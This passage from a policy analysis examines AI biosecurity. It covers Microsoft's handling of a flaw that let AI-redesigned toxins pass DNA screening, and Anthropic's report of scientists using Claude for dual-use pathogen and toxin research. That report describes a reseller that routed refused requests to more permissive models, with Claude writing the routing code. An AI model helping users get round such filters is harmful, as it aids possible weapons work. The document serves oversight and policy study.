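Another complaint is that restrictions burden legitimate research. Those proposing the data restrictions reply that most biological data should stay open and only a narrow band needs protection, Axios reports in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Carter and Butchello similarly expect few tools to reach levels 3 and 4. This limits the burden, but neither group shows that the gain is worth it, because neither estimates how much misuse its scheme would prevent.

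### How Microsoft disclosed a flaw in DNA screening

In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Microsoft researchers began work on the flaw in synthesis screening that let AI-redesigned proteins through. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they borrowed a practice from computer security and kept the flaw confidential while they spent ten months working on a repair with DNA providers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers.

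The flaw was secret for only about half of what Microsoft calls a two-year confidential project. The team described the flaw in a December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, after providers had begun using the fix. *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025.

The repair greatly improved detection. The average rose to 72%, according to eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the preprint gives an average of 97% for the variants most likely to keep their harmful function. The higher figure matters more for safety because a redesigned toxin that no longer works is no threat. But the researchers did the study entirely on computers, as Science News notes in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, so they only predicted which variants would keep their function. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based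 biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the repaired software still works against widely used design tools, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve.

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted restraint. The team published the findings but withheld the sensitive data and code, which it sorted into tiers by hazard. Anyone who wants access must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. The material can be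 declassified when the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The endorsement matters for the many scientists whose journals require open data. The funding will be harder to copy, because Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, which few university laboratories could afford.

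Decisions about access may also lack independence. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-authored the study, so an organisation that helped produce the findings controls who can check them. Microsoft doesn't name the members of the review committee. Publishing their names and the number of requests and refusals would let outsiders judge whether the committee treats critics fairly, without revealing anything hazardous.

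### Attaching a record of origin to a design

Screening software mostly compares DNA orders with known dangerous sequences, so an entirely new design may not match any of them. The provider then has to either question the customer, which takes time, or fill the order without knowing what it is for, as NTI explains in *Risky Business*.

The proposed remedy is to send a record of origin with the design, and Lattice Automation and NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a standard format for it. Design software would record who made the design, which tools they used, what they changed and when, the intended use, and the results of any earlier safety checks. Suppose a company orders DNA for a new industrial enzyme that resembles nothing in nature. The record might show that the designer started from a harmless enzyme and altered it in ordinary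 steps, so the provider could approve the order without a long exchange of emails.

Lattice Automation and NTI assume that nobody has tampered with the software that writes or reads the record, which is a large assumption for a security measure. Records are most useful for clearing honest customers quickly, which leaves providers more time for the remaining orders. A missing record would mean little at first, because the format has to work alongside orders that have none. Managed access would make the records more reliable, because a developer who hosts a design tool can ensure that it always writes one, whereas anyone who downloads an open tool can remove that function.

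## Reporting suspected misuse to other companies, governments and the public

When an AI company detects someone using its model for suspicious biological work, it may be the only one that knows. The company can ban the account without telling anyone, or it can warn other companies, the authorities or the public. Companies can't share such warnings through the Forum's evaluation group, because its members may discuss only public information.

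Anthropic has now tried warning other companies, governments and the public. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, mostly concerns hacking, propaganda and surveillance, but one part describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence before. Google seems to have done so two days earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on 8 September and, according to NTI's Nathan Paxton, includes a single incident in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. That user's purpose sounds plain, but Anthropic's cases are harder to interpret. The company thinks the most worrying cases will usually be hard to interpret, because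 people who state a harmful aim openly tend to be unsophisticated, while more capable ones make requests that look like ordinary science.

### What Anthropic disclosed and to whom

Anthropic published the five cases in outline:

- A platform resold access to Claude to scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve. One request was for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked it.
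- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judges that the weaker ones gave limited, mostly clerical help.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters let it through because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus.
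- A researcher with state support built a catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
- A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

After investigating the first case in May 2026, Anthropic privately shared its findings with the affected AI labs and with government authorities. It does not name the labs or the governments. For the other four cases, it says only that it shared intelligence "where appropriate".

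Anthropic says it withheld the names of the institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques, but it names chikungunya and identifies the type of bird flu. An attacker would learn little from the names alone. But Anthropic also explains why chikungunya might suit an attacker. Readers did not need this explanation to follow the case, and Bostrom would call it an attention hazard.

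The company reached no conclusion about what the scientists intended. It calls them working scientists and writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm".

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic does not say how many. A company that reported every user with a worrying affiliation would therefore mostly report civilian researchers doing ordinary work.

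### Warning rivals about the chikungunya case

Anthropic's filter had blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya application. The company investigated anyway, partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found that the platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The developer was already using a competitor's model for some of the requests that Claude would refuse.

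Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform, and warned the other labs and the authorities. The operator returned within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about its results.

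So the ban did not end the work, and it probably pushed more of the requests to other companies. That is a strong reason to warn them, because a company that only bans its own users leaves the next one to discover the problem on its own. But the case is poor evidence that warnings work, because Anthropic does not say what the other labs received or whether any of them acted. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic also doesn't name the model that received the refused requests or say whether that model answered. If it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no company may have been able to block the platform's access.

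A lab can give a rival a useful warning without sharing dangerous biological information. To find the platform on its own service, the rival needs account details, technical traces and a rough idea of the subject, but not the grant application. However, these details can identify people, and many of the platform's customers may have been doing harmless research. A rival with a more permissive model may also be earning money from the diverted requests.

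Anthropic told the labs and authorities in May and the public in September. Millett recommends a similar order for disclosing weaknesses in DNA screening, where the finder first tells the people who can act on them.

### Judging intent

*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz, quotes two specialists who read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. She said AI could let them "hide in plain sight"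 behind research that seems legitimate.

Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, though he finds it concerning that a military institution was doing it. Volz does not say that Weber or Monarez saw anything beyond the report, so they may have had no more evidence than any other reader.

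Anthropic combined technical signs, such as the pathogen involved and the model's ability, with social ones, such as the user's country, institution and efforts to hide. Paxton doubts that such evidence is conclusive, writing that "the use of a tool tells almost nothing about the user's intent." He argues that a state's decision to seek a bioweapon comes from its long-term strategy, far from the daily work of a laboratory, and can change when the strategy does.

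The scientist may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A Claude user might therefore answer honestly about the purpose of an experiment and still be wrong.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from the cases whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also pays for research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. He accepts that concealment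 can be a sign of weapons work, but it can also mean that scientists want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues.

The published evidence fits Koblentz's reading better than Weber's. These users differ from other virologists and toxin researchers mainly in that they hid who or where they were, and anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide something to use Claude. The instruction in the fifth case to keep descriptions vague is harder to explain this way, but a scientist on a confidential but peaceful programme might give the same instruction.

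Anthropic banned the accounts in the fourth and fifth cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to settle what the research was for before acting. A company should want stronger evidence before giving a scientist's name to a government than before banning the scientist, because a mistaken report could have much worse consequences for an innocent person than losing a useful tool.

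### Harm to scientists and between states

Anthropic withheld names from the public partly because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm, but it does not say whether the findings it gave to the authorities included names. A scientist named in those findings might have trouble getting a visa or come under investigation, and might never learn why. Koblentz and the unnamed expert do not raise this danger directly, but if they are right about the evidence, some of the people described in the findings could be innocent.

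Leaving out the countries also has a drawback. Gounder mentions China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as places where Anthropic blocks Claude. Weber responded to the report by saying that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons and that it is imperative to deny their researchers access to these models. Because outsiders don't know which countries the five cases came from, scientists in all of these countries may look a little more suspect.

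Paxton considers suspicion between the US and China a danger in itself. He describes a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms in response. He is mainly concerned with the race for AI superiority, but misuse reports could feed the same cycle. Anthropic writes that AI companies will see things that governments cannot, and that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value. A rival government could take this as an admission that American chatbots gather intelligence on its laboratories. If it then told its scientists to use only domestic models, Anthropic could no longer observe the kind of activity that made the report possible.

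### Whether anyone can check the cases

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an unnamed user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The user gives no reason to think the cases are false, but is right that outsiders can't check them, because they can't examine the messages, confirm the link to a military institute or test Anthropic's judgement that its weaker models gave limited help with bird flu.

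Anthropic stands to benefit from some of its conclusions. It says that its filters work well in the areas they cover, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through managed access, which Weber also supports. But it also admits that the platform returned within days and that the filters allowed most of the work in the last three cases, which a company writing only to flatter itself would probably have left out.

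An independent reviewer could read the records in confidence and publish an opinion, much as METR did for Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research. The public would still not learn the names, but it would no longer have to rely only on the company's account.

### What the law requires

Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to publish the report. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching the attempts and disclosing them, but called it bad news that this was voluntary. He told Bettelheim and Owens (*How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026) that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks.

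State laws on incident reporting probably would not have required a private report either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- death or injury that results when someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them;
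- harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include expert-level help with a biological weapon;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

None of the five cases appears to qualify, because Anthropic reports no injuries and the deception came from users. A model's help with a biological weapon would qualify only after it had caused harm, so a report would come too late to serve as a warning.

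New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The amended act's definition of an incident closely follows California's, so it would probably exclude these cases too.

Legislators could extend the duty to suspected misuse, but they would need to set the threshold carefully. Anthropic's 30-day review suggests that a duty to report every worrying affiliation would overwhelm officials with reports about ordinary science. A narrower duty might apply only after a company has investigated a user and found specific evidence of dangerous work.

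### Where a private report could go

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a channel for its members, who signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) proposes a forum that the US government would host and pay for. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a "threat fusion center" to combine company reports with secret intelligence. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposes a set of warning signs, each with an action agreed in advance.

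| Proposal | What people would share | Who would receive it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Other member companies | Each company, since sharing is voluntary |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Risks of biological AI models, test results and government priorities | Government, industry, academics and civil society, with secret material for cleared staff | Left open, though government would be the host |
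| Hersman | Suspicious patterns, high-risk requests and answers, and secret intelligence | Cleared staff from government and companies | Companies and government together |
| Panjabi | Evidence that a warning sign has appeared | Not specified | Whoever agrees the warning signs, in advance |

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel suits part of the chikungunya case. *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats as activity aimed at gaining unauthorised access to AI models or manipulating them. This definition covers a covert reseller but may not cover a paying customer in a permitted country who asks suspicious questions about a pathogen.

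The channel also reaches few companies. Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is a member, so none would receive a warning this way. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, but it gives no numbers and no example of a warning about a user. The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership and to build channels to governments where needed.

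The Johns Hopkins proposal would do more to tell companies what to look for. It grew partly out of a November 2023 meeting of 51 people from industry, government and other organisations, where company representatives asked the government to clarify which biological risks matter most. Some company staff would seek security clearances so that officials could brief them on secret material. The proposal mainly concerns what models can do, and has little on how to respond to a particular user.

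Hersman's center comes closest to handling a case like Anthropic's. Companies would report signs of misuse to it, and government analysts could compare them with intelligence that the companies never see. She would start with biology. She also addresses two legal reasons for companies to stay silent. Export-control law can make it a crime to pass on information that helps someone build a weapon, and competitors who pool information may face antitrust complaints. A center with a clear legal mandate could decide who may receive which information, and could combine anonymised data itself so that companies don't have to share it with each other.

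To win the companies' trust, Hersman would bar the use of shared data for law enforcement or to punish companies, and would exclude logs that identify users. These rules would protect innocent scientists, but they would also remove much of what Koblentz says he needs to judge a case, because nobody can look up an unidentified researcher's publications and funding. A compromise would be to let the center ask for a name only after independent reviewers agree that the anonymous evidence justifies the request.

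The center would also be an American institution. Hersman expects its staff with security clearances to be US citizens and would link the center to allies later, perhaps starting with the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand). Most countries represented in the AIxBio Global Forum would not receive information directly from the center.

Panjabi focuses more on when to act than on whom to tell. In 2023, when he was the White House's top biosecurity official, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Hospital data from the area showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

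He wants similar agreements for AI, based on three warning signs:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert. His remedy is independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA provider or runs it through an automated laboratory. He wants biological design tools to mark their output so that investigators can trace it.
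- AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He would expand screening by DNA providers and automated laboratories, and of the machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

As Anthropic describes them, none of its five cases would set off any of these warning signs. The users were trained scientists, and the report mentions no order for dangerous DNA. This would help prevent overreaction to cases that may be innocent. But most of Panjabi's remedies need to be in place before a warning sign appears. Testing models before release, for example, cannot help with a model that people are already using. Testing can also show only that a novice could get expert help from a model. The first evidence that a novice has done so will probably be in an AI company's records, and Panjabi does not say whom the company should tell.
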